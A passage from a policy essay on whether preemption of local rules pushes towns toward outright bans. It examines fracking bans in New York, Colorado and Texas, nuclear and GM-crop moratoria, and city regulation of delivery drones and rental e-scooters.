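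In a review of *Preemption Choice*, a 2009 book edited by Buzbee, the legal scholar Michael Greve replies (under the same title) that critics of ceilings assume the worst of federal regulators and the best of everyone else. State officials and jurors may have warped incentives too. A company that sells nationwide answers to at least 51 regulators, and obligations that are each reasonable can add up to too much regulation. Greve also points out that courts once used several constitutional doctrines to protect interstate business from state law. Most of these disappeared after the New Deal of the 1930s, so preemption now has to provide the protection that all of them once did.

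Opponents of broad preemption accept part of this. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Two* concedes that a uniform rule makes sense when states would demand physically incompatible products or when differing rules would destroy economies of scale, but describes such cases as rare. Greve's argument is strongest for goods that cross state lines and much weaker for a gas well, which stays under the rules of one place.

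Uniformity also can't justify preempting state rules without setting a federal one. A federal rule of 0.3 and no rule at all are equally uniform, so a defender of this kind of preemption needs a separate reason to think that no rule is the right one. In *Null Preemption*, the legal scholar Jonathan Remy Nash (2010) looked for such reasons and found few. The clearest applies when one state's rule would impose costs on other states and the costs of a national rule would exceed its benefits.

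Nash's main example is greenhouse gases from cars. The EPA refused to let states limit these emissions while arguing that it couldn't, or at least wouldn't, limit them itself. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's argument in 2007, but two years later the EPA still had not acted. Nash warned that even people who trust agencies to preempt state law should be wary when an agency does so by the "back door", without putting its own rule in place. He wanted Congress to restrict the practice and courts to be skeptical of it.

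In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, mainly on the ground that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate them in response to global climate change, according to Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026). The law professor Ann Carlson had argued that this would restore all of the states' options, because if the Act doesn't cover these gases, it can't stop states from regulating them, as the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath* (2026) reports. But the EPA had maintained in its 2025 proposal that the Act would still block any state standards for new cars.

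### Dryden's ban on gas drilling

New York's towns ended up in nearly the situation described in the last row of the table. Many of them lie above the Marcellus Shale, a deep layer of rock that also runs under Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia and holds a large amount of natural gas. Companies could not extract this gas at a profit until they combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which they pump water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock. A single well can need a million gallons of water or more, which can take up to 200 truckloads to deliver.

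New York had regulated drilling since 1963. In 1981 the legislature added a clause to the Oil, Gas and Solution Mining Law that overrode all local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries". Local governments kept their authority over local roads and their rights under the property tax law. The legislature barely explained why it overrode local laws, and it could not have had fracking of the Marcellus Shale in mind.

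Dryden is a farming town near Ithaca with fewer than 15,000 people. Companies began leasing gas rights there in 2006, and one of them, Anschutz Exploration, eventually held leases on about 22,200 acres, more than a third of the town. Justice Phillip Rumsey wrote in the trial court's decision, *Anschutz Exploration Corp. v Town of Dryden* (2012), that the company had spent about $5.1 million there. Residents organized against drilling and in April 2011 gave the town board a petition with 1,594 signatures asking for a ban.

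Helen Slottje, a former corporate lawyer who advised towns for free, argued that a town that couldn't regulate drilling could still ban it through zoning, a local government's power to decide which uses of land it permits and where. The ABA Journal's *No Fracking Way* credits her research as the basis of bans in nearly 200 New York municipalities.

In August 2011 Dryden's board voted unanimously to amend its zoning ordinance to ban gas and oil exploration, drilling, storage and waste disposal anywhere in the town. The amendment also declared state and federal drilling permits invalid there. Anschutz sued six weeks later. In Middlefield, which includes part of the village of Cooperstown, a landowner who had leased land for drilling sued over a similar ban.

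Rumsey upheld Dryden's ban in February 2012 and struck down only the provision that tried to cancel other governments' permits. An appeals court agreed in 2013. On June 30, 2014, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld both towns' bans by five votes to two.

### "How" and "where"

Judge Victoria Graffeo, writing for the majority in *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*, relied on two earlier disputes about gravel mines. In 1987 the court had held that a state mining law with a similar clause stopped towns from regulating how mines operated but not from deciding where they could go. In 1996 it had let a town exclude mining from all its zoning districts. Graffeo applied the same distinction to gas. Towns could not govern "the details, procedures or operations" of drilling, but they could ban it within their borders.

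The companies argued that if the law overrode only local rules on operations, the legislature would have had no need for the savings clause, which protects towns' control over roads and taxes. Graffeo answered that rules on roads and taxes do affect operations, so towns would have lost these powers without the clause. A town can limit the number of daily truck trips or the weight of the trucks, and a special property tax on gas wells depends on how much they produce. The court also noted that when the legislature wants to override zoning, as it has for hazardous waste sites, it usually says so and protects local concerns in some other way, but the drilling law did neither.

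Judge Eugene Pigott's dissent argued that Dryden and Middlefield were regulating the industry "under the pretext of zoning". Ordinary zoning divides a town into districts and lists the uses permitted in each. The two towns' ordinances instead imposed a blanket ban on a whole industry and went into detail about storage, equipment and materials. Pigott concluded that prohibiting an activity "is, in effect, regulation".

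Pigott has a point on the stringency scale, since a ban is the strictest possible rule. It is odd for a legislature to stop a town from telling a driller how to store wastewater while letting the town expel the driller altogether. Robert Alt's *A Policy Analysis of Local New York Laws Banning Oil and Gas* (2012) had already made a similar complaint about the trial court's ruling, arguing that the towns' worries about chemicals and pollution were exactly what the legislature had left to the state's environmental regulator, and that bans would drive investment to Pennsylvania and Ohio.

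But the majority's line makes sense if the state law was meant to spare drillers from conflicting technical rules. A driller working in ten towns under one state rulebook loses that uniformity if an eleventh town adds its own requirements for well casings. If the eleventh town bans drilling instead, the driller loses that town's gas but can still follow one rulebook in the other ten. Federal control of airspace and some federal AI bills divide power in a similar way, with the federal government controlling how a technology works and lower governments controlling land.

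The ruling left towns some options between banning drilling and allowing it. They could permit drilling in some districts and exclude it from others, limit truck traffic and tax production, but they could not set their own standards for wells, chemicals or waste. As Samuel Boxerman (2014) pointed out for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, the decision gave towns broad power over whether and where companies drilled but warned courts to examine closely any local rule on how they did it. A cautious town lawyer would therefore have found a ban easier to defend than a list of conditions.

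### Whether conditions would have changed the towns' choices

By the time of the ruling, about 170 municipalities had passed roughly 70 bans and 100 temporary moratoria, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York's Highest Court Upholds Local Zoning Control of Fracking* (2014). By October, FracTracker Alliance's *Current High Volume Horizontal Hydraulic Fracturing Drilling Bans and Moratoria in NY* (2014) listed 80 bans and 100 moratoria, some of which had probably expired, and campaigns for similar measures in 86 other places. Many other municipalities had passed resolutions saying they were open to fracking.

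The bans are weak evidence of what towns that couldn't regulate drilling would have done if companies had been ready to drill. New York State stopped issuing permits for large-scale fracking in July 2008 while it studied the environmental effects, and it kept that moratorium in place throughout the lawsuits over the bans. Hall (2014) noted in *Wallach v. Town of Dryden and Local Control of Hydraulic Fracturing* that no such drilling was under way in the state during the lawsuits. A town that banned fracking risked an expensive lawsuit, but it didn't give up any jobs or royalties that year.

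In *No Fracking Way* (2018), the law professor Caroline Cecot examined the 688 New York towns in counties above the Marcellus or Utica shale. From 2010 to 2013, 57 of them banned fracking and 123 adopted moratoria. Twenty-seven towns did both, starting with a moratorium, so about 150 towns adopted at least one of the two measures, a little over a fifth of the total.

Bans and moratoria had different causes. Towns were more likely to ban fracking if more people in their county drank from private wells, which the state doesn't inspect or treat, or if local farms used more water for livestock. They were less likely to ban it if companies had drilled there before. Politics also mattered. Counties with more registered Democrats and Greens had more bans, as did counties that recycled more. The recycling rate was the strongest predictor of moratoria, which usually lasted a year, while exposure to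 water risks made no clear difference. Cecot suggests that many moratoria were symbolic, which would make sense when the state already had one.

The link with drinking water fits the idea that some towns would have accepted drilling under better protection. Cecot reads the bans as a sign that people who relied on wells didn't trust the state's proposed rules. Some upstate residents asked why the state planned special restrictions around the watersheds that supply New York City but not around other aquifers and private wells. In 2012, the International Energy Agency warned gas companies that they should support stronger environmental rules if they wanted to avoid bans. It estimated that its proposals would raise the cost of production by about 7 percent.

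However, a town well above average on all three of Cecot's measures of household and livestock exposure was only about 1 percent more likely to adopt a ban. Every town in the study had the same legal powers, so the study can show which towns adopted bans but not how many would have chosen conditions instead.

The reasons towns gave suggest that some might have accepted regulation instead of a ban, while others probably would not have. Tusten wrote that its ban was meant to protect drinking water, and Wales noted that it depended entirely on wells. Stricter local rules on waste and well construction might have satisfied them. Middlefield's board feared that industry would "irreversibly overwhelm" the town's rural character, and it excluded a range of heavy industries along with drilling. Dryden's board also wanted its town to remain rural. Well-casing standards would not have addressed that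 concern, so both towns probably had ideals close to 1 and would have banned drilling anyway.

Payments to towns may have been the missing middle option as much as regulation was. Cecot cites Robert Cheren (2014), who found that places without a share of drilling revenue were more likely to ban fracking. New York had no revenue-sharing rules at the time, though its towns could tax gas wells as property. A payment to each affected town would have made a ban more expensive without taking away anyone's power to impose one.

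The state's decision is the best evidence against the theory that a lack of middle options caused the bans. Unlike the towns, the state environmental department could set any condition it liked. In 2011 it published draft rules that would have closed some areas to drilling and required site-by-site environmental reviews. In December 2014 it announced a ban, after the health commissioner, Howard Zucker, reported "significant public health risks" that needed years of study, according to a news story reposted by Toxics Targeting. The ban became official in June 2015.

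Local bans were also one of the state's reasons for its own ban on fracking. Joe Martens, the environmental commissioner, cited the Dryden ruling and calculated that local measures and the state's proposed setbacks would leave only 37 percent of New York's Marcellus Shale open to drilling. *NYS Ban on Hydraulic Fracturing*, a critical commentary from the law firm Barclay Damon, replied that 37 percent was still a vast area. Martens also mentioned the low price of gas and the cost of supervising the industry. So even if local governments' inability to set conditions on drilling had led to a few extra bans, those bans would have been one of several considerations in the state's decision.

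Some people had expected the ruling to have the opposite effect. In 2012 rumors spread that Governor Andrew Cuomo might lift the state moratorium and let each locality decide, a compromise the industry cautiously welcomed, according to IHS Markit's *New York Appeals Court Upholds Local Shale Gas Ban*. When the appeals court sided with Dryden, an industry lawyer called it "the ultimate out" for Cuomo in The Washington Times (2013), because the governor could now allow drilling under strict rules and let towns refuse it. Local vetoes could have given the state a middle option, but Cuomo's administration didn't use them that way.

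Public opinion was close to evenly split when the towns were deciding. In a 2011 poll of 941 adults, 47 percent of upstate residents opposed fracking, 37 percent supported it and 16 percent were unsure. Nationally, the Pew Research Center found that opposition rose from 38 percent in March 2013 to 47 percent in November 2014 (National Geographic 2014). The available options are more likely to decide the outcome in a community this divided than in one where nearly everyone agrees. But the towns that banned fracking weren't a random sample of upstate New York and may have been less divided. Dryden's petition had more than 1,500 signatures in a town of fewer than 15,000 people.

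### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's courts divided power between the state and local governments in almost the opposite way. In 1992 the state's Supreme Court struck down the city of Greeley's total ban on drilling, but in another case it let counties apply land-use rules that didn't conflict with state rules on operations. In July 2012 Longmont, a city north of Denver, tried to regulate within those limits by adopting conditions on drilling that included keeping new wells out of residential areas. The state's oil and gas commission promptly sued. That November about 60 percent of Longmont's voters approved a ban on fracking.

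In May 2016 the state's Supreme Court struck down Longmont's ban and a five-year moratorium that Fort Collins voters had approved. The court held that a city could not forbid a practice the state permitted and regulated. In 2019 the legislature gave localities the middle options through Senate Bill 181, which lets cities and counties control where wells go, limit noise and other surface effects, charge fees, carry out inspections, impose fines and set stricter standards than the state's. A trial judge ruled in 2020 that the new law had not revived Longmont's ban.

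Local policy has since varied as the threshold model predicts. Weld County, which produces most of Colorado's oil, set up its own permitting office and kept approving wells. Neighboring Boulder County wrote some of the strictest rules in the state. But the two counties had different politics and very different stakes in the industry long before 2019, and a ban was no longer clearly available to either. The Colorado experience shows that localities will use graduated instruments when they get them, but not how many would otherwise have chosen a ban.

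Denton, Texas, banned fracking although it had wide powers to regulate it. The city, northwest of Dallas, had about 280 gas wells within its limits. In 2013 it required new wells to be at least 1,200 feet from homes, but state law exempted projects with earlier permits from later rules, and a company then drilled within a few hundred feet of houses. In November 2014 about 59 percent of Denton's voters approved a ban on fracking. The state responded in May 2015 with House Bill 40, which lets cities regulate only above-ground activity, such as traffic, noise and lighting, and only in ways that are commercially reasonable and don't effectively prohibit drilling. Denton repealed its ban the next month.

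| Place and period | Could localities ban drilling or fracking? | Could they set conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2014 | Yes | Only through zoning districts, road rules and property taxes |
| Colorado, 1992 to 2019 | No | Yes, if the conditions didn't conflict with state rules |
| Colorado, since 2019 | Probably not outright | Yes, including conditions stricter than the state's |
| Texas, since 2015 | No | Only reasonable limits on activity above ground |

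Longmont and Denton support the idea of a missing middle better than Dryden does, because in each case the city tried conditions, something blocked them, and voters then chose a ban. But residents were growing angrier about drilling near homes throughout this period, and that anger could have led to mild rules early on and a ban later even if nobody had challenged the rules. Other Colorado cities, including Fort Collins, voted to stop fracking without first losing a dispute over conditions.

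Pennsylvania's Act 13 of 2012 overrode nearly all local environmental and zoning rules on drilling and required localities to allow reasonable development of oil and gas. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court held important parts of the law unconstitutional, relying on an environmental rights clause in the state constitution.

### Nuclear plants and modified crops

Federal law has left states in a similar position with nuclear power. The federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of reactors, so a state can't require a thicker containment wall. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. Two utilities sued, but in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the law because states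 had always decided whether they needed a power plant and could afford it. The Court accepted California's explanation that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down at great expense to customers.

The Court warned that a moratorium based on safety fears would be invalid. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, disagreed with that part. Blackmun argued that Congress had taken over only the regulation of how companies build and run nuclear plants, so a state that thought the plants too dangerous could refuse to allow any. The New York court later made much the same distinction for gas wells.

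By the mid-2010s, 16 states restricted new nuclear plants. Some had conditions like California's, others required approval by voters or the legislature, and Minnesota had a flat ban. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions between 2016 and 2022. The lack of middle options is a weak explanation for the original moratoria. American utilities ordered no new reactors from 1979 until well into the 2000s, mostly because of cost and weak demand, so for decades the moratoria had few projects to stop. States also kept some middle options, such as refusing to let a utility charge customers for an overpriced plant.

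The European Union approves genetically modified crops for all its members. Before 2015, a country had to justify banning the cultivation of an approved crop with new evidence of risk to health or the environment. At least eight countries had nevertheless banned MON 810, an insect-resistant maize and the only modified crop that farmers were growing in the EU. Directive 2015/412 gave governments a safer legal route, letting them restrict or prohibit cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects on farmers, as long as these don't contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Governments still can't change that assessment or set their own safety standards for the seed.

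By the October 2015 deadline for crops that the EU had already approved or was then considering, 19 of the 28 members had asked to exclude all or part of their territory. Seventeen asked to exclude all of it, and the other two asked on behalf of regions: Belgium for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. But governments could already take the milder step of requiring farmers to keep modified crops a certain distance from other fields. Most of them wanted no modified crops at all, and several had bans before the directive existed.

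The directive's supporters also hoped that countries able to opt out would stop blocking approvals for everyone else. The industry had hoped for the same result from local vetoes in New York, and neither group got it. The EU approved no new genetically modified crop for cultivation over the next ten years.

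## City rules for drones and shared e-scooters

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how drones fly, while cities have a say over where they take off and land. Similarly, New York's towns may decide where companies drill for gas but not how. Rental e-scooters reached many of the same cities as drones in the same decade, but cities could regulate them with nearly every option between a ban and unrestricted permission.

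### Air and ground

The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), a fact sheet written with the Department of Transportation, sets out the federal view that the FAA has exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace at any altitude. Under this view, a city can't set flight paths for safety reasons, license drone pilots or require geofencing, which is software that keeps a vehicle out of a mapped area. It also can't copy an FAA rule into its own code and enforce it.

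A city can regulate drones for other purposes, such as privacy, if its law doesn't conflict with federal rules or prevent drones from making reasonable use of the airspace. The FAA thinks courts would very likely strike down a ban on flights over an entire city, even one meant to protect privacy. A ban on low flights over parks or schools would be more likely to survive. Cities can also choose takeoff and landing sites, decide where a drone's operator may stand, punish voyeurism, and restrict flights low enough to substantially interfere with a landowner's use of the property.

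Drone delivery companies have extra protection from city rules because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 overrides state and local laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of federally authorized air carriers. A city may therefore be able to enforce a rule against a hobbyist but not against a delivery company that flies over the same street hundreds of times a day.

Cities' power to limit drone noise is also uncertain. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in a case about Burbank, California, that cities could not control aircraft noise. Bender (2026), in *Limitations on regulating drones at the local level*, advises Colorado's municipalities that the ruling would probably apply to drones, although noise limits might be easier to defend if a city made them part of its zoning.

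### Newton's ordinance

Newton, a city just west of Boston, tried to regulate drone flight itself. Council members proposed rules in August 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy, and the council passed an ordinance in December 2016. The court's decision in *Singer v. City of Newton* (Young, 2017) describes the ordinance's requirements.

The ordinance covered pilotless aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds. Owners had to register them with the city clerk. Nobody could fly a drone below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission, over city property without the city's permission, or beyond the operator's line of sight. The ordinance also banned using a drone for surveillance or in a way that interfered with manned aircraft. A first violation brought a warning, and later ones brought a $50 fine.

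These rules look like middle options between banning drones and allowing them freely. Michael Singer, a doctor and Harvard professor who flew drones in Newton with an FAA certificate, sued over the registration requirement, the two permission rules and the line-of-sight rule.

Singer argued that federal law left cities no room to regulate drones. Judge William Young disagreed, because the FAA had written that zoning, privacy and trespass were generally matters for states and cities. Young therefore examined whether each of the four rules conflicted with federal law.

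Newton's registration requirement failed because the FAA had said that states and cities could not add their own without its approval, which Newton had not sought. Newton argued that cities could register model aircraft because a federal appeals court had recently barred the FAA from doing so. Young answered that Newton's rule covered all drones, not only model aircraft.

The permission rule for city property had no altitude limit, so it reached into airspace that Congress had put under federal control, which alone was enough to invalidate it. Young also considered the two permission rules together. The FAA generally required small drones to stay below 400 feet, and Newton prohibited flights below that height without the landowner's permission. A pilot who wanted to cross a block of twenty houses would have needed twenty permissions. Young called the result "an essential ban on drone use"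 and found that it defeated Congress's 2012 instruction to the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace.

Newton's line-of-sight rule for drones failed because the FAA already had one. The FAA's rule let a second person watch the drone and allowed the agency to grant waivers. Newton's rule had neither exception, so it restricted flying more than the federal safety rule did.

The rest of the ordinance stayed in force because Singer had not challenged it, and Young noted that Newton could redraft the parts the court struck down. The city appealed but later asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Rupprecht Law. The Daily Journal pointed out that the decision did not hold that federal law overrides every local rule affecting airspace, and did not settle how close to the ground the national airspace reaches.

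In its 2023 fact sheet, the FAA took a firmer position on both points. It became more lenient on registration, accepting local requirements that are purely administrative and don't regulate safety or airspace. The agency's view doesn't bind courts the way a statute does, but a city lawyer who wants to avoid a lawsuit will usually follow it.

Unlike the New York towns, which could still ban drilling, Newton could neither ban drone flights nor set strict conditions on them. It kept its power over the ground, where a city can write intermediate rules, but those rules affect flights only indirectly.

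### What cities do with launch sites

The simplest use of that power is to ban takeoffs and landings in parks. The National Park Service did this on federal parkland in 2014, and many cities have similar rules. By 2017, Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone had counted more than 130 localities in 31 states with drone rules of some kind. A rule that covers only takeoff and landing doesn't stop someone from launching a drone from a backyard and flying it over the park.

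New York City's power over launch sites supported a near-ban on drones for years and then a permit system. A 1948 law allowed aircraft to take off and land only at approved places, which made it illegal to launch a drone almost anywhere in the city. In July 2023 the police department began to issue permits, for which pilots had to apply at least 30 days in advance and pay $150.

Package delivery makes launch sites much more important. Amazon's drones carry packages weighing less than 5 pounds up to 7.5 miles from a warehouse. In October 2026 the company had 16 active U.S. sites and planned to offer the service to 500 cities and towns by the end of the year (Kaye, 2026, *For Drone Deliveries in Flight*). The next month Walmart announced plans to expand to 300 sites with the drone company Zipline.

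Amazon planned to make Westborough, Massachusetts, one of its drone delivery sites. In October 2026 the town's residents overwhelmingly approved a bylaw restricting the deliveries, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts town approves new bylaw to restrict Amazon drone deliveries*. On October 30 Amazon asked to withdraw its application to the town's planning board. The company said it would submit a revised plan, according to CBS News' *Amazon withdraws controversial drone delivery plan in Central Massachusetts town for now*.

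Amazon's drones would have flown up to 7.5 miles from their launch site in Westborough, over parts of 15 neighboring municipalities. *After backlash, Amazon withdraws plans for drone deliveries* (Gehr, 2026) describes the Massachusetts Municipal Association's complaint that officials in those municipalities had little opportunity to take part in the decision. The flight area would have been about 177 square miles, roughly eight times the area of Westborough. Westborough could regulate the launch site, but its neighbors could regulate little more than where drones landed, and Amazon's drones drop packages from the air without landing.

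This gives the host town more power than its stake justifies. If it refuses a site, residents of other towns lose a service some of them want. If it accepts, they get the noise as well as the deliveries and can't set conditions on either.

Amazon applied to build a drone base at a warehouse in the north of Portland, Oregon, and neighbors objected to the noise, loss of privacy and environmental effects. On October 14, 2026, all 11 city councilors present voted to let the city consider a building moratorium, according to OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026). State law then required the council to wait at least 45 days before adopting one.

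Kaye reported in early December that the council would soon vote on an emergency moratorium. Elana Pirtle-Guiney, one of the councilors who proposed it, said it was meant to pause construction until the city had written rules. A neighborhood representative warned that the council could not easily undo an approval. Amazon canceled its meeting with the permitting department the day before the vote.

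Some places allow drone delivery sites but restrict where they can go. Belvedere, a small city north of San Francisco, voted 3 to 2 in September to advance rules that keep delivery hubs away from homes and limit where drones may land (Callister, 2026, *Belvedere approves Marin’s first commercial drone delivery rules*). The American Planning Association (2023) described a more ambitious version, in which cities would draw zoning maps for different drone activities, but it would need federal and state support.

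North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, also moved to restrict or prohibit drone delivery. Officials elsewhere have deferred to the FAA, even though the agency leaves them control over land use. The threshold model predicts such different responses from towns with few options. But the towns also differ in how close they are to warehouses, how well opponents have organized and how much legal risk officials will accept, and nobody has compared them systematically enough to separate these causes.

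Cities that accepted a drone site had little control afterward. Amazon flew drones from College Station, Texas, and in 2024 asked the FAA to let it increase its flights there from about 200 to 469 a day. Residents complained about the noise, and the mayor wrote to the FAA to oppose the request. The noise ended only when Amazon stopped flying there in 2025, after deciding not to renew its lease.

### State and federal drone law in late 2026

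States can remove local powers that federal law leaves in place. According to the statute published by the Florida Senate, Florida cities may not regulate drones' flight paths, altitude, equipment or pilots, or refuse a drone delivery service a permit because of its launch site's location. They can still enforce setback and landscaping rules that apply to everyone.

The 2023 law that added the provision on launch sites also exempted the sites, except for their stairwells, from the state building code, according to the Florida League of Cities' *Bill Summary Details* (2023). The league, which represents the state's municipalities, still listed the bill as one it supported.

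Texas prohibits most local rules on drone flights, with exceptions such as rules for special events and the city's own drones. Arizona chose a middle option. Its cities can restrict drones in their parks, but a city with more than one park must leave at least one open to drones.

Colorado's legislature considered a bill to restrict local drone rules in 2026, but a committee shelved it at its first hearing, according to Bender. The Greenfield Recorder's *Velis to refile drone bill, says towns can act until state does* (2026) reports that Massachusetts state senator John Velis plans to introduce a bill in January 2027 with rules for commercial delivery, and that he has said towns can act until the state does.

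Federal rules are changing too. Delivery drones fly out of their operators' sight, which the FAA has so far allowed only through individual waivers. In August 2025, it proposed Part 108, a set of general rules for such flights. Congress set a deadline of December 7, 2026, for the final version, which was still under White House review on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

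Part 108 would make it easier for companies to open new sites but would not give cities new powers over flights. Laura Kilgarriff, an aviation lawyer, told Kaye that more municipalities may then test how much they can control through land use.

A second proposal would allow graduated restrictions, but the FAA would control them. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that in May 2026 the agency proposed a process for owners of fixed facilities to apply for restrictions on drone flights overhead. Congress had asked for such a process in 2016. Meanwhile, 25 states had passed their own laws on drones near critical infrastructure, according to DroneXL (2026).

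The proposal does not specify whether it would override those laws. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked the FAA to add that it would. If the FAA agreed, a state trying to protect a power plant might have to rely on the plant's owner to apply and on the FAA to approve the application.

### San Francisco's scooters

In late March 2018, Bird, LimeBike (later Lime) and Spin put hundreds of rental scooters on San Francisco's streets without approval. Riders left them across sidewalks and rode among pedestrians. In April the city attorney, Dennis Herrera, ordered the companies to stop operating unlawfully, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted to require permits. Meanwhile, city workers impounded scooters.

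In May the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency told the companies to remove every scooter by June 4. Any company that operated without a permit after that date risked fines of $100 per scooter per day and losing its chance at a permit. The companies complied, and the city had no legal rental scooters for about 19 weeks.

Twelve companies applied for permits, and at the end of August the agency chose Scoot and Skip, neither of which had taken part in the spring launch. A one-year trial starting October 15 allowed each company 625 scooters at first, and the agency could later raise the combined limit from 1,250 to 2,500. Lime asked a court to stop the trial, arguing that the selection had been unfair, but the judge refused.

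In October 2019 the agency issued new permits to four companies, including Lime, and allowed each to start with 1,000 scooters. Every scooter now had to have a lock so that riders could attach it to a rack instead of leaving it on the sidewalk.

The June order effectively banned shared scooters, but the city already had a permit system to replace the ban. The ban cleared scooters from the streets and gave the agency time to choose operators, while the prospect of a permit gave companies a reason to obey. If the city could only have banned or allowed scooters, the companies would have had more reason to fight the order.

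San Francisco also changed how it handled later inventions, creating an Office of Emerging Technology in 2019 to review companies' plans to test devices in public spaces before the devices appeared there. Kaye found a similar reaction among officials now facing delivery drones, some of whom regretted responding late to data centers, ride-hailing and e-scooters. The scooter experience may therefore be one cause of the drone restrictions, in which case the two are not fully independent cases to compare.

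### Caps and trials in other cities

Portland, which is now considering a moratorium on drone bases, kept scooter companies out until it had rules, then ran a 120-day trial starting in July 2018. It gave three companies permits for about 2,000 scooters, charged them 25 cents a trip and required them to share data. Riders took about 700,000 trips. In the city's survey, about a third of local riders said they would otherwise have driven or hailed a car for their last trip. Portland began a longer trial in 2019.

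Chicago also tested shared e-scooters before expanding their use. In 2019 it allowed ten companies to operate 250 scooters each in one part of the city for four months. The next year it allowed three companies to operate a total of 10,000 scooters over a much larger area, excluding downtown and the lakefront. It then approved a permanent program.

After an e-scooter rider died in Nashville in May 2019, Mayor David Briley proposed removing all the scooters. That summer, the city council voted instead to halve the companies' fleets and choose a smaller number of operators through a competition. Because they could cap the fleets, the mayor and council didn't have to settle their disagreement by choosing either extreme.

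The National Association of City Transportation Officials, a group of city transport departments, counted 109 American cities with scooter programs in 2019, 45 percent more than a year before. Permission was common and growing, but the count leaves out cities that refused scooters, such as Beverly Hills, which banned rental scooters in July 2018. A full comparison with drones would also need the number of cities that considered scooters and turned them down.

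Even cities that permitted shared e-scooters differed widely in how strictly they limited them. San Francisco's first limit of 1,250 scooters was about one for every 700 residents. Paris later allowed 15,000, about one for every 140.

### Atlanta's night ban

Atlanta restricted rental hours instead of the number of scooters. The city had required permits since early 2019, but four riders died in and around Atlanta between May and early August. Mayor Keisha Lance Bottoms had already stopped issuing new permits when the city banned rentals between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., starting August 9. The companies enforced the ban by switching off their scooters remotely, so almost nobody could break it.

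Omar Asensio and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of micromobility on car displacement*, used the ban to test whether scooters replace car trips. If they do, some people who could no longer rent a scooter at night would drive or hail a car, and traffic would slow. The researchers used Uber data to compare car travel times before and after the ban, in areas where people often used scooters and around the city's main stadium on soccer match nights.

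The ban increased travel times by an estimated 9 to 11 percent for ordinary evening trips and an estimated 37 percent after the matches. A 20-minute drive would have taken about two minutes longer on a normal evening and about seven minutes longer after a match.

The design has two strengths. The ban came with little warning, so few people could have changed their habits in advance, and the scooters were shut down remotely, so the researchers didn't have to guess how many riders obeyed. But the ban began just as schools were reopening after the summer, when traffic usually changes anyway. The study also covered only one city over a short period. A 10 percent increase is large given that scooters made up a small share of the city's trips, so it would be unwise to apply the figure to other cities without a similar test.

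The study did not weigh the extra traffic against the injuries that the ban may have prevented, and a city would need both to decide whether the ban was worthwhile. Still, it shows that a partial ban has drawbacks for people who never ride scooters, and that a regulator can measure them. Because scooters stayed legal in the daytime, Atlanta could have changed the ban's hours in response to such evidence without rebuilding the service.

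### The Paris vote

Paris had one of the most detailed sets of scooter rules when its voters rejected the service. Scooters had arrived in 2018, and about a dozen companies soon competed there with no limit on numbers. In 2020 the city chose three operators, Lime, Dott and Tier, and allowed each of them 5,000 scooters. It also created dedicated parking spaces. After a rider killed a pedestrian in 2021, the companies used geofencing to slow scooters to 10 kilometers an hour in hundreds of busy areas, compared with a limit of 20 elsewhere.

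The operators' contracts were due to end in August 2023. The city could have renewed them, cut the fleets, raised the fees, chosen a single company or let the contracts lapse. Mayor Anne Hidalgo instead called a vote for April 2 and promised to follow the result, although it was not legally binding. She had said in January that she favored ending the service.

Parisians voted for or against self-service scooters in the city, and about 89 percent of the votes were against. Turnout was about 7.5 percent, or roughly 103,000 of 1.38 million registered voters, so fewer than 7 percent of registered voters voted against scooters. The scooter companies blamed the low turnout on the limited number of polling places and the lack of online voting. They had offered free rides on polling day to encourage customers to vote.

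A vote "for" would have kept a system with caps and speed limits, so voters were not choosing between a ban and unrestricted permission. Suppose the existing rules were at 0.4 on the stringency scale. A voter would then choose a ban over them only if the voter's ideal was above 0.7. On that assumption, the result suggests that those who turned out were much more hostile than they needed to be to choose a ban over no rules at all.

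The ballot left out everything stricter than the existing rules but milder than a ban. If the city had instead offered a fleet cut that put the rules at 0.7, anyone with an ideal below 0.85 would have preferred that to a ban. The ban would have lost its majority if about 44 percent of the people who voted against scooters had ideals between 0.7 and 0.85. The vote can't show whether they did.

As in the agenda-setter model, whoever wrote the question could influence the answer. Less than a year later, in February 2024, the city put a fee on the ballot instead of a ban, asking whether to charge heavy cars a special parking rate. About 55 percent of those who voted agreed, with turnout below 6 percent, and the higher rate took effect that October.

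The operators removed their scooters by the end of August 2023 and sent many of them to other cities. The vote had not covered electric bicycles, which the operators continued to rent out in Paris, and Parisians could still ride their own scooters. These close substitutes probably made the rental ban easier for the city to impose.

Other cities abandoned middle options without a public vote. Madrid licensed three companies to operate 2,000 scooters each but canceled the licenses in 2024, saying the companies had failed to control where customers parked. Melbourne's council considered tougher rules for its two operators the same year but voted 6 to 4 to cancel their contracts, ending the city's trial. Both cities chose a ban when less strict measures were available, so the lack of middle options can't explain these decisions.

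### State law on scooters

State governments mostly left cities in control of scooters. Florida's 2019 scooter law gave riders the rights and duties of cyclists but still let local governments regulate scooters on their streets and sidewalks. A Florida city can therefore cap, relocate or ban rental scooters, but it can't refuse a drone base because of where the base is located.

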